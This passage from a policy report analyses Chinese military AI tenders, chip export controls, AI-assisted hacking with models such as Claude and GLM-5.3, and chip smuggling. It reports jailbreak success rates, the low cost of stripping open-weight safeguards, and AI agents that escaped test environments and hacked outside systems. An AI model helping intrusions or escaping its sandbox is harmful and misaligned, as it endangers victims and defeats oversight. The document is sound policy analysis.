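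Since early 2025 many PLA tenders have named particular language models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a unit that in August 2025 wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists more examples that congressional investigators found. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it wanted to run four Chinese model families on an internal network with no internet connection. Another notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. Some of this is plainly office work that any large organisation might automate.

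PLA institutions are also divided about how useful DeepSeek is to them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Units that are experimenting with it may accept limited usefulness. The Decoder reports that the CSET researchers think Beijing is betting on small gains that add up over time rather than waiting for a breakthrough. If so, the PLA can get some of what it wants from models well behind the frontier.

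PLA units have also asked for American chips. WireScreen, a firm that tracks Chinese companies, analysed more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific chip models by units and military academies. Nearly half were for the A100 and A800, two export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The quantities were often small. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* mentions three requests for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek's largest reasoning model.

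In their December 2025 annual report on China's military, Pentagon officials similarly listed military uses for language models, including writing code for cyber operations and answering questions for decision-makers. They wrote that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate" private breakthroughs, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). That wording does not establish that the PLA has a finished system. Officials also judged that chip restrictions had constrained China's AI industry, although smugglers had probably supplied chips to companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei for projects of possible military significance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

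### Finding and hitting targets

To hit a ship at sea, the PLA first photographs the ocean by satellite and uses software to pick out a warship from the fishing boats. Other software compares the picture with radar and radio signals and estimates where the ship is heading. An officer then chooses a missile, which flies to the area and finds the ship with its own sensor, and someone checks the damage. Most of the targeting tenders that Probasco and colleagues found were for the early steps of finding, locating and tracking.

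Saving time in those steps matters a great deal because ships move. Suppose analysts need an hour to identify a destroyer in a satellite photograph, and the missile then flies for fifteen minutes. At 30 knots, the ship could by then be up to 37.5 nautical miles from where it was photographed. If AI cuts the hour to ten minutes, that radius shrinks to 12.5 nautical miles. The area the missile might have to search is then a ninth as large, because area grows with the square of the radius.

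None of this requires a frontier model, because image recognition and the merging of sensor data depend on fairly small, specialised models. It is harder to obtain satellites, communication links that survive jamming, and images and sound recordings of American ships and submarines. Large models can still help engineers build small ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) draws on more than 80 academic papers and patents to report that Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. According to TechRadar, the Jamestown Foundation supplied research for that review, and Reuters verified it and found about two dozen more cases.

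The PLA has good reason to want this help. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed people from the militaries and governments of six countries who had dealt directly with the PLA. They concluded that it could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means hitting targets not planned in advance. AI might reduce that weakness, though the same finding suggests that years of experiments have not yet eliminated it.

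### Advising commanders

The PLA also wants software that reads incoming reports, predicts what will happen next and proposes a plan, which could let its commanders act before American commanders do. In some of the tenders, it asked for predictions of social unrest and political tension based on news and social media. In at least one, it asked for help planning military responses to major world events.

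Part of the PLA's motive for adopting AI is distrust of its own officers. Since the mid-2010s, Chinese military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A machine that supplied some of this judgement would be more useful to the PLA than to an army that trusts its officers.

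Of the four uses, this one probably gains most from a strong general model. But the model also needs combat data to learn from, and China last fought a major war in 1979, so developers depend on exercises and simulations. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which Jones and colleagues think could slow decisions in combat. Faster advice won't help much if the two disagree about it. Corruption is also a problem. Jones and colleagues mention fabricated maintenance and logistics records, and a model that relied on them to plan a campaign would count broken trucks as working.

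Probasco and colleagues see a different danger, that commanders who rely too much on these systems may misread a crisis and escalate it. The harm would be a war that neither side wanted. This is a poor argument for chip controls, because a Chinese general with an unreliable model may be more dangerous than one with a good model. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington talk to Beijing about responsible use, which seems better suited to this danger.

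### Drone swarms

In a swarm attack, hundreds of cheap drones fly at a defended site together. Software divides the targets among the drones and reassigns targets when some drones crash. The defenders use up their interceptor missiles, and the remaining drones or the aircraft behind them get through.

A small model on each drone recognises targets and steers when the enemy jams the radio link. CSET suggested in 2021 that the PLA might adopt such onboard AI because it worried that its own networks were weak. On the ground, a larger model could turn an officer's order into instructions for each drone. McFaul and Bresnick found a tender for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. Probasco and colleagues describe another tender, for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Companies fly thousands of drones in light shows, but those drones follow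 planned routes and do not come under fire.

For drones that run AI on board, factories matter more than data centres. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. China also now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to a Washington consultancy's findings reported in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The drones' chips can be cheap, and slow enough to fall far below BIS's limits. Developers need larger chips to train the model, but they can train it once and copy it to every drone.

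### Designing weapons

Engineers have simulated weapons on computers since the 1940s. They calculate how air flows around a missile or how a warhead explodes, try many designs and build only the promising ones. Most of this work is conventional physics simulation on supercomputers. AI can speed it up by learning to approximate the slowest calculations.

McFaul and Bresnick give two examples of PLA units seeking Nvidia chips. In May 2025 a laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research that included modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Such modelling can show how visible an object is to radar and heat sensors, which matters when designing stealthy aircraft or missiles to shoot them down. In July 2024 another unit wanted ten million core hours on a supercomputer, with access to Nvidia chips. A core is one of the calculating units inside a processor, and a hundred 64-core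 processors would do that much work in about 65 days. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China's nuclear weapons laboratory had also obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, although it had been on the Entity List since 1997.

It is hard to tell how much the chips contributed to China's weapons. American laboratories used computers slower than a modern phone to design the nuclear warheads now in service. A new weapon also needs materials, wind tunnels, test flights and a factory, any of which may delay it longer than a chip shortage would. BIS does not say in its published reasons for the export controls which Chinese weapon they would delay, or by how long.

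### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

In their November report on Chinese models, two House committees said that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to IANS. Zhipu is a leading Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. The committees understood the bureau's duties to include signals intelligence, cyber-espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for high confidence.

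The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits alone don't show whether Zhipu was building hacking tools for the bureau. The bureau may instead have wanted help with ordinary software, since a PLA notice in October 2024 had asked for GLM models on a military office network. The visits do suggest that the bureau wanted more than the published weights, which it could have downloaded without a visit.

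BIS had already put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military modernisation. Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis. The committees now want to extend federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek, and to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. Such rules would not stop the Cyberspace Force from using GLM, so the visits are better evidence for the Entity List decision than for the new proposals.

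### A war over Taiwan

American planners' worries about the PLA are mostly about Taiwan. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson 2026) summarises the Pentagon's view that China has made progress towards its military goals for 2027, including capabilities for a war over the island, despite purges of senior officers. In 2024 China tested "essential components" of its invasion options, including strikes on American forces in the Pacific and blocking access to ports, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The 2027 deadline is for being able to fight, and there is no public evidence that Chinese leaders have chosen that year for an attack.

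To invade Taiwan, China would have to carry an army across a strait at least 80 miles wide and keep it supplied. The Center for Strategic and International Studies simulated such an invasion 24 times in a wargame published in 2023. In most rounds, Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped the invasion, but the Americans and Japanese lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. They won mainly by sinking the Chinese fleet with submarines and long-range missiles, so AI would have to protect that fleet to change the outcome.

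One way would be to find the submarines. Jones and colleagues call undersea warfare the Chinese navy's Achilles' heel, and the PLA has issued many tenders for AI that can recognise underwater targets by their sound. Neither the 2023 game nor other well-known public wargames isolated the effect of AI, so there is no published figure for it. A rough calculation gives some idea of how good the AI would need to be.

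Suppose the PLA has a 2% chance of sinking any given American submarine on each day of a two-week battle. A submarine would then fight for an average of 12.3 of the 14 days. If AI doubles the daily chance to 4%, the average falls to 10.9 days, a loss of about 12%. To cut the average by more than a third, AI would have to raise the daily chance fivefold, to 10%. These numbers are invented, and even 12% might matter in a close battle, but a big improvement in detection can have a rather small effect on a short war. The PLA would also need many more sensors in the water, because software can't recognise a sound that no microphone has picked up.

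The other way would be to destroy the aircraft and ships that fire the missiles. In the 2023 wargame, most of the aircraft the United States lost were destroyed on the ground, at bases whose positions China already knows. The PLA needs many missiles to attack those bases, but very little AI. Faster targeting would matter more against ships at sea, and against aircraft and launchers that move between small airfields and hidden sites. American and Taiwanese forces will also use AI to hide, deceive and shoot back, so the PLA gains only to the extent that AI helps it more than it helps them.

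China might need AI even less for a blockade. Most merchant ships broadcast their identity and position, and shipping companies would avoid a declared danger zone because few insurers would cover them. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only a couple of weeks' worth of natural gas. If the United States sent convoys, the PLA would have to decide whether to attack them, and targeting would matter again. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon also expects China to use information operations during a blockade to isolate the island further, and language models could make those operations cheaper.

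### Would the PLA rely on American technology?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. Huang wants to sell chips to China, but his reasoning is sensible, because a careful general would not build a weapon around parts that an enemy designed and could stop supplying.

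PLA units have asked for American AI hardware in hundreds of tenders since 2023, according to McFaul and Bresnick. This shows that the PLA is interested in such chips, but not that it relies on them. Many tenders require Chinese technology, and a Jamestown Foundation researcher who analysed several hundred tenders described a shift towards it, though Reuters could not confirm the shift, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters also could not determine whether the PLA had acquired its Nvidia chips before the controls began, according to The Jerusalem Post. Quite possibly laboratories buy the best chips they can find for research, while the builders of operational systems stick to Chinese ones.

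McFaul and Bresnick have a stronger reply that doesn't depend on which chips the PLA owns. DeepSeek trained its models on American chips, so if the PLA runs one of them on a Huawei server, it still benefits from American hardware. This link may weaken, since McFaul and Bresnick note that Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips.

A second objection is that the PLA needs very few chips. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, dismissed the quantities in the tenders as tiny because an advanced AI system usually uses at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Rizzo was defending the company's sales, but small orders are also a problem for the controls, because it is very hard to cut off a customer that wants eight chips at a time. If chips ran short in China, the government could supply the PLA before commercial users such as shopping sites.

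Supporters of the controls can reply that they aim to hold back the civilian laboratories whose models the PLA adopts, as McFaul and Bresnick explicitly argue. This position is coherent, but it changes the policy's target from the PLA to the whole Chinese AI industry, so the military benefit has to outweigh much larger drawbacks.

The third objection is that tenders show what the PLA wants, not what it has. The CSET researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the proposals produced working systems that the PLA adopted. Recorded Future (2025), a threat analysis firm, judges that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted both Chinese and foreign models for it. Some uncertainty is normal in intelligence work, and evidence of intent is valuable because a government that waited for proof of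 a finished weapon would act too late to prevent it. But the case for the controls depends partly on how much stronger AI has made the PLA, which the tenders cannot show.

### How complete the four accounts are

Finding targets is the best explained of the four uses, and even there nobody has said publicly how much difference the controls make.

| Question | Finding targets | Advising commanders | Drone swarms | Designing weapons |
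|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why? | Missile and naval forces, to keep American ships and submarines from stopping an invasion | Headquarters staff, to act faster and make up for weak officers | Units attacking Taiwan, to exhaust its air defences | Military laboratories, to match or defeat American weapons |
| With what AI capability? | Image and sonar recognition; merging of sensor data | A strong general model | A small model on each drone, perhaps a larger one on the ground | Physics simulation, partly sped up by AI |
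| By what steps? | Clear from satellite to missile | Clear up to a faster decision | Clear in outline | Clear up to a better weapon |
| Whom does it harm, and how badly? | American crews, and Taiwan if the fleet gets through; no estimate of AI's share | No victim named, except in the case of accidental war | Taiwan's defenders and population; no estimate | No victim named |
| By when? | China's 2027 goal covers the forces, not the AI | No date | No date | No date |
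| On what evidence? | Many tenders, and research papers; no proof of use in the field | Tenders, and Chinese complaints about officers | A few tenders, and China's factories | A few requests for chips and computing time |
| What difference do chip controls make? | Probably little for small models; unmeasured | Perhaps more, if they hold back Chinese laboratories | Little on board the drone | Some for large simulations; unmeasured |
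| Grade | Partly specified | Asserted | Partly specified | Asserted |

The grade for using AI to advise commanders applies to the claim that faster decisions would give China a military advantage. The danger of accidental war is partly specified, but it is a reason for talks with Beijing.

Wargame designers could supply some of the missing numbers. They could play the same invasion twice, once with the targeting speed the PLA might reach using unrestricted American chips and once with the speed it might reach without them, and count the surviving ships on each side. The Pentagon may already have done this in secret. If so, it could publish the difference in surviving ships without revealing how it estimated either speed.

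## AI-assisted hacking and powerful open-weight models

Warnings about Chinese AI and hacking often combine two threats. In one, the Chinese state uses AI to break into American networks. In the other, a Chinese company publishes a model that hacks so well that anyone who downloads it becomes dangerous. The attacker and the model can come from different countries. Chinese spies have reportedly used an American model, and a criminal in Brazil could use a Chinese one.

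### State hackers, before AI and with it

Two Chinese state hacking groups have broken into American networks, and nothing public suggests that either needed AI. In 2023 Microsoft and the US government revealed the group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. It had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had stayed inside some of them for at least five years. Because some of these targets, such as water companies, had little information worth stealing, American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. The other group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected records of many people's calls. The Chinese government denies responsibility for both.

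AI therefore matters for what it adds to this, which is most likely scale. Skilled hackers are scarce, and each can work on only a few targets at a time.

Anthropic published the first detailed case in November 2025, reporting that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude two months earlier against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only four to six important decisions per campaign. If labour were the only limit, the same number of hackers could then attack five to ten times as many targets.

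As many as four of the attacks, or about 13%, succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its claims.

Some outside researchers doubted that Claude could have done so much for spies when security professionals often found it unhelpful. That doubt is much weaker now, because newer models have completed much harder attacks in tests. Others complained that Anthropic had not released technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let other companies check its account. That complaint is still valid. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group but did not publish its reasons, and the company favours tighter controls on China.

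CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another case, which came to light in October 2026. CrowdStrike is an American security company that gives "Panda" names to groups it links to China. VAPOR PANDA attacked several high-value targets using a DeepSeek model, another commercial model and ARTEX. ARTEX is a free Chinese program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points, but it works just as well without permission.

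Both cases concern espionage. Nobody has publicly reported a Chinese attack in which AI helped to cut off power or water, although Volt Typhoon shows that state hackers want the access needed for such an attack.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes how AI could make that danger worse. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, a list that a spy agency would have kept to itself. *2028* is unusually concrete about why it matters who builds such a model first,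 though the scenario it describes did not happen.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For two weeks, only vetted security partners could use it. Zhipu then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

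An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then build an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to do something the owner would not allow. The published results suggest that GLM-5.3 has caught up with the best American models at finding flaws but not at building exploits.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Zhipu | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
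| Score for progress towards an exploit (ExploitBench) | Zhipu | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser (ExploitBench) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Complete takeover of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |

Zhipu's figures come from a news report by Baptista and Chen, and Anthropic's from a blog post by Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*. A difference of six attempts in 410 could be due to chance, so on this evidence GLM-5.3 was roughly as good at complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier, scored zero on the takeover test.

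A success rate of 4% is still dangerous, because an attacker can let the model try a hundred programs and use the four exploits that work. In another trial that Vonk describes, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

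GLM-5.3 is less reliable at longer operations. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic sells a competing product, but government testers have reached a similar view. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), judged in July that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February. In September it called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. CAISI also found that Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, outperformed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at building exploits.

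The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP rely on these findings in their November report. In the foreword, the two chairmen attribute the comparison with Mythos Preview to "an American frontier AI developer" without naming Anthropic. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

The lag has shortened only slightly. GLM-5.3's weights appeared a little under five months after Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, Britain's AI Security Institute had already estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The abilities of a five-month-old model have changed more. A year earlier, such a model could not build complete exploits for a modern browser, so its publication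 mattered less.

### Models that agree to help

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes. Anthropic notes that when CAISI tried a common jailbreak on a DeepSeek model from 2025, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. More recently, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards.

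These figures show that some Chinese developers do less to prevent misuse, but not that they want it to happen. Safeguards cost money, and according to Anthropic, only three of China's 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results by last year.

Users can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, as they can with any open-weight model. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200, and the House committees' chairmen put it at a few thousand dollars. Even a model that refused every malicious request at release would be dangerous a week later. Knowing what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards is therefore more useful than knowing what it refuses at release.

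### The South Korean banks

The House committees call South Korea "an early warning". From late September 2026, someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to Smalley (2026) in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 victims and Shinhan Bank about 25,000. Other banks had far fewer. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reports 119 affected customers at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. Shinhan's attackers obtained names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which scammers could use to offer fake loans.

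Customers may also have withdrawn money because of the attacks. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. These balances also change for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a quarter, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the hackers caused.

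CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the attacker. The attacker used ARTEX, the program that Vapor Panda also used, mainly with the model DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model, through Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic.

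CrowdStrike has only "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) bases this on the Chinese origin of ARTEX and the instructions the attacker typed in Chinese. The attacker also asked where to sell stolen Korean data. In one session, the user wanted a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher educated in Guangdong, but *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike could not confirm that this person was the attacker. None of this evidence implicates the Chinese government.

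The case only weakly supports the claim by South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that AI now lets people "hack with ease even without specialized skills". According to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, CrowdStrike wrote that the attacker combined AI with traditional hacking abilities. The résumé, if it was the attacker's own, also suggests professional knowledge. CrowdStrike concluded that AI had let one attacker carry out several break-ins in a short time. This is again a gain in scale, this time for someone apparently after money.

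The attacker's main model is also a reason for caution about tests. Developers usually call a faster, cheaper version of a model "flash". If that is true here, the attacker did most of the work with a model weaker than GLM-5.3, and a rule that covered only the most capable open models might not have applied to it.

### Two sets of remedies

One government can try to deter another. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it linked to Salt Typhoon. Washington can also threaten to respond in kind if Chinese hackers black out an American city. Deterrence may fail, especially once a war has begun, so utilities also need to find intruders and be able to run their equipment by hand. American AI companies can help by watching for spies among their customers, which is how Anthropic found the 2025 campaign.

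Deterrence is less useful when the attacker is a criminal whom nobody can identify. The measures that might help come before and just after a model's release:

- Evaluation. Government testers measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, ideally before the developer publishes the weights. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 some weeks afterwards.
- Agreed release rules. Developers in both countries could promise to give defenders early access to a model above a certain level of ability, and to hold back the weights until the defenders have had time to use it. Zhipu allowed two weeks.
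- Patching. Software makers repair the flaws that such a model can find, and banks, hospitals and utilities install the repairs.

China has its own reasons to agree to release rules, because Chinese banks use much of the same software as Korean banks and criminals can attack them with the same model. But release rules would do little about Chinese state hackers, who could still use models that Chinese companies keep private. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would reduce the danger from criminals abroad, but it might increase the danger from the Chinese state, whose hackers would have models that foreign defenders could not examine.

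South Korea has concentrated on defence. Its banks are hiring specialists and testing their own systems with AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that regulators may relax the rules separating banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use AI for defence. The trade-off is that this separation also keeps some attackers out.

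### Would fewer chips have prevented these attacks?

Chip controls would not have stopped Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, which apparently did not use AI. The controls would not have stopped the 2025 campaign either, because the hackers used Claude, and Anthropic supplied the computing power along with the model. Only better checks on Anthropic's customers could have kept the hackers out.

The Vapor Panda campaign and the Korean breaches are less clear cases. DeepSeek trained earlier models on American chips, and its recent models might have been less capable if it had had fewer of them. But both attackers could have used other commercial models. Using a model to attack a few banks also takes far less computing power than the threshold in the remote-access rule.

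Chip controls had their best chance of working with GLM-5.3. Anthropic argues that limited computing power is the main constraint on Chinese laboratories, and says that executives at those laboratories say the same. In June, the security executive Pukar Hamal told Axios that China lacked the chips and data for a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Zhipu, already on the Entity List and reportedly training models on Huawei's chips, announced GLM-5.3 two months later.

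The way Zhipu made the model also limits what the controls can do. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The improvement in hacking therefore came from further training, which usually takes much less computing power than building a new base model. Stricter controls might have delayed the base model, but once Zhipu had it, the further training probably took little computing power.

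A delay would still have some value. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If GLM-5.3 had appeared 12 months after Mythos Preview instead of five, defenders would have had seven more months to repair the flaws Mythos Preview found. With that model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security flaws in a month as they had averaged in 2025, and browsers update themselves. But a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner may not install a repair even years later. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly organisations patch, and nobody has published an estimate that combines the length of the delay with the speed of patching.

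### American models and Chinese defences

Misuse is not limited to Chinese models, since Claude and Grok also appear in the cases above. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their own AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, without any criminal telling them to. But Anthropic could close the spies' accounts and improve its monitoring, whereas Zhipu cannot take GLM-5.3 back from someone who has downloaded it. The same would be true of an American open-weight model, so a policy aimed at this danger would cover both countries' models.

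Open weights also help defenders. A small software company that cannot get access to Mythos 5 can use GLM-5.3 instead to find and fix vulnerabilities in its code. Zhipu released a service called OpenVuln for this purpose. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders will benefit, but think the weak safeguards significantly strengthen attackers.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably varies by system. A defender who owns the code and can update it quickly gets to use the model first. But if the manufacturer of an old water pump will never repair a flaw, learning about it helps an attacker and not the pump's owner.

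GLM-5.3 may also add less to hackers' abilities than its scores suggest. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. But few people can do this, and most of them have legitimate jobs. A free model matters more for attackers who lack these skills or want to hit many targets at once.

### How complete the two accounts are

The account of the danger from open-weight models is more complete than the account of state hacking. It includes measured abilities, real victims and a date that has already passed, and mainly lacks an estimate of what any policy would change. The account of state hacking is weaker on the harm, because the known AI-assisted cases involve spying, while the fear of a blackout is based on break-ins from before AI.

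| Question | Chinese state hackers using AI | Anyone using a published Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why? | State-sponsored groups, to spy and to prepare for a crisis | Criminals anywhere, mostly for money |
| With what AI capability? | Any strong model, American or Chinese, that can do most of the work of a break-in | A model that can build complete exploits; weaker ones may be enough |
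| By what steps? | Clear for spying; the step from access to a blackout is plausible, but no public case involves AI | Clear from release to download to stolen data |
| Whom does it harm, and how badly? | Users of power, water and telephones; no estimate of AI's share | At least 68,000 people in South Korea; no estimate for a larger attack |
| By when? | Spying since 2025; no date for disruption | Since autumn 2026 |
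| On what evidence? | Two company reports, with little public proof of who was responsible | Tests by Anthropic, Irregular and the US government; CrowdStrike's investigation |
| What difference do chip controls make? | None if the hackers use American models; more if a Chinese laboratory would otherwise be first to a new ability | Some months of delay at best, useful only where defenders patch in time |
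| Grade | Partly specified | Partly specified |

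## Theft of American AI: chips, models and trade secrets

Chinese laboratories have built their models partly with American technology. They bought much of it lawfully, but American officials and companies accuse them of getting the rest by smuggling chips, renting chips abroad through front companies, copying models through fraudulent accounts, and obtaining secret files from insiders or by hacking.

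All four are intermediate steps toward possible security harms. They can also cost American companies money, although smuggling doesn't cost the manufacturer a sale, since somebody paid for every smuggled chip. If a hospital in Wuhan uses such a chip to read X-rays, it is hard to identify anyone who is harmed. The danger arises when, for example, a laboratory uses the chip to develop missiles. The national security case against theft therefore depends on evidence of how the technology is used, which is much thinner than the evidence of theft.

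### Smuggled chips

A typical smuggler sets up a company outside China, orders servers in its name, and ships them to China under a false description. In one case, which American authorities investigated as Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with the invented brand "SANDKYAN" and declared them as adapters. The smugglers exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and one defendant has pleaded guilty. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes this case and a much larger one in its 2026 report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. In the larger case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China, using dummy servers to fool auditors. The $2.5 billion figure is an allegation from an indictment, so it is less certain than the $160 million.

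Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026).

The chips' end users are harder to identify. A senior administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. An earlier news report had put the number of chips at several thousand. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) points to another kind of buyer. Some blacklisted universities do weapons research, which makes them more worrying customers than DeepSeek, but they may also use chips to forecast the weather.

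### The Megaspeed affair

The biggest current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out access to them. Its critics suspect three things, each with different legal consequences. Megaspeed may have sent chips into China, which would be smuggling. It may have been a Chinese company with a Singapore address, in which case its suppliers needed licences from late 2023, even for chips that stayed in Malaysia. Or it may have been a genuine Singapore company with Chinese customers, in which case renting them access to chips outside China was lawful until the rule of November 2026.

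The public evidence is strongest for the Chinese customers. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters examined internal Megaspeed records listing $13.3 billion in contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware, including transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Alibaba unit's deposits totaled $3.6 billion. These payments are as consistent with a large rental as with smuggling.

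In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), former Biden administration official Chris McGuire sets out the case that Megaspeed was a front. Three weeks after the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, a new Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. The timing is suspicious, but a prosecutor would still have to show who controlled the new owner.

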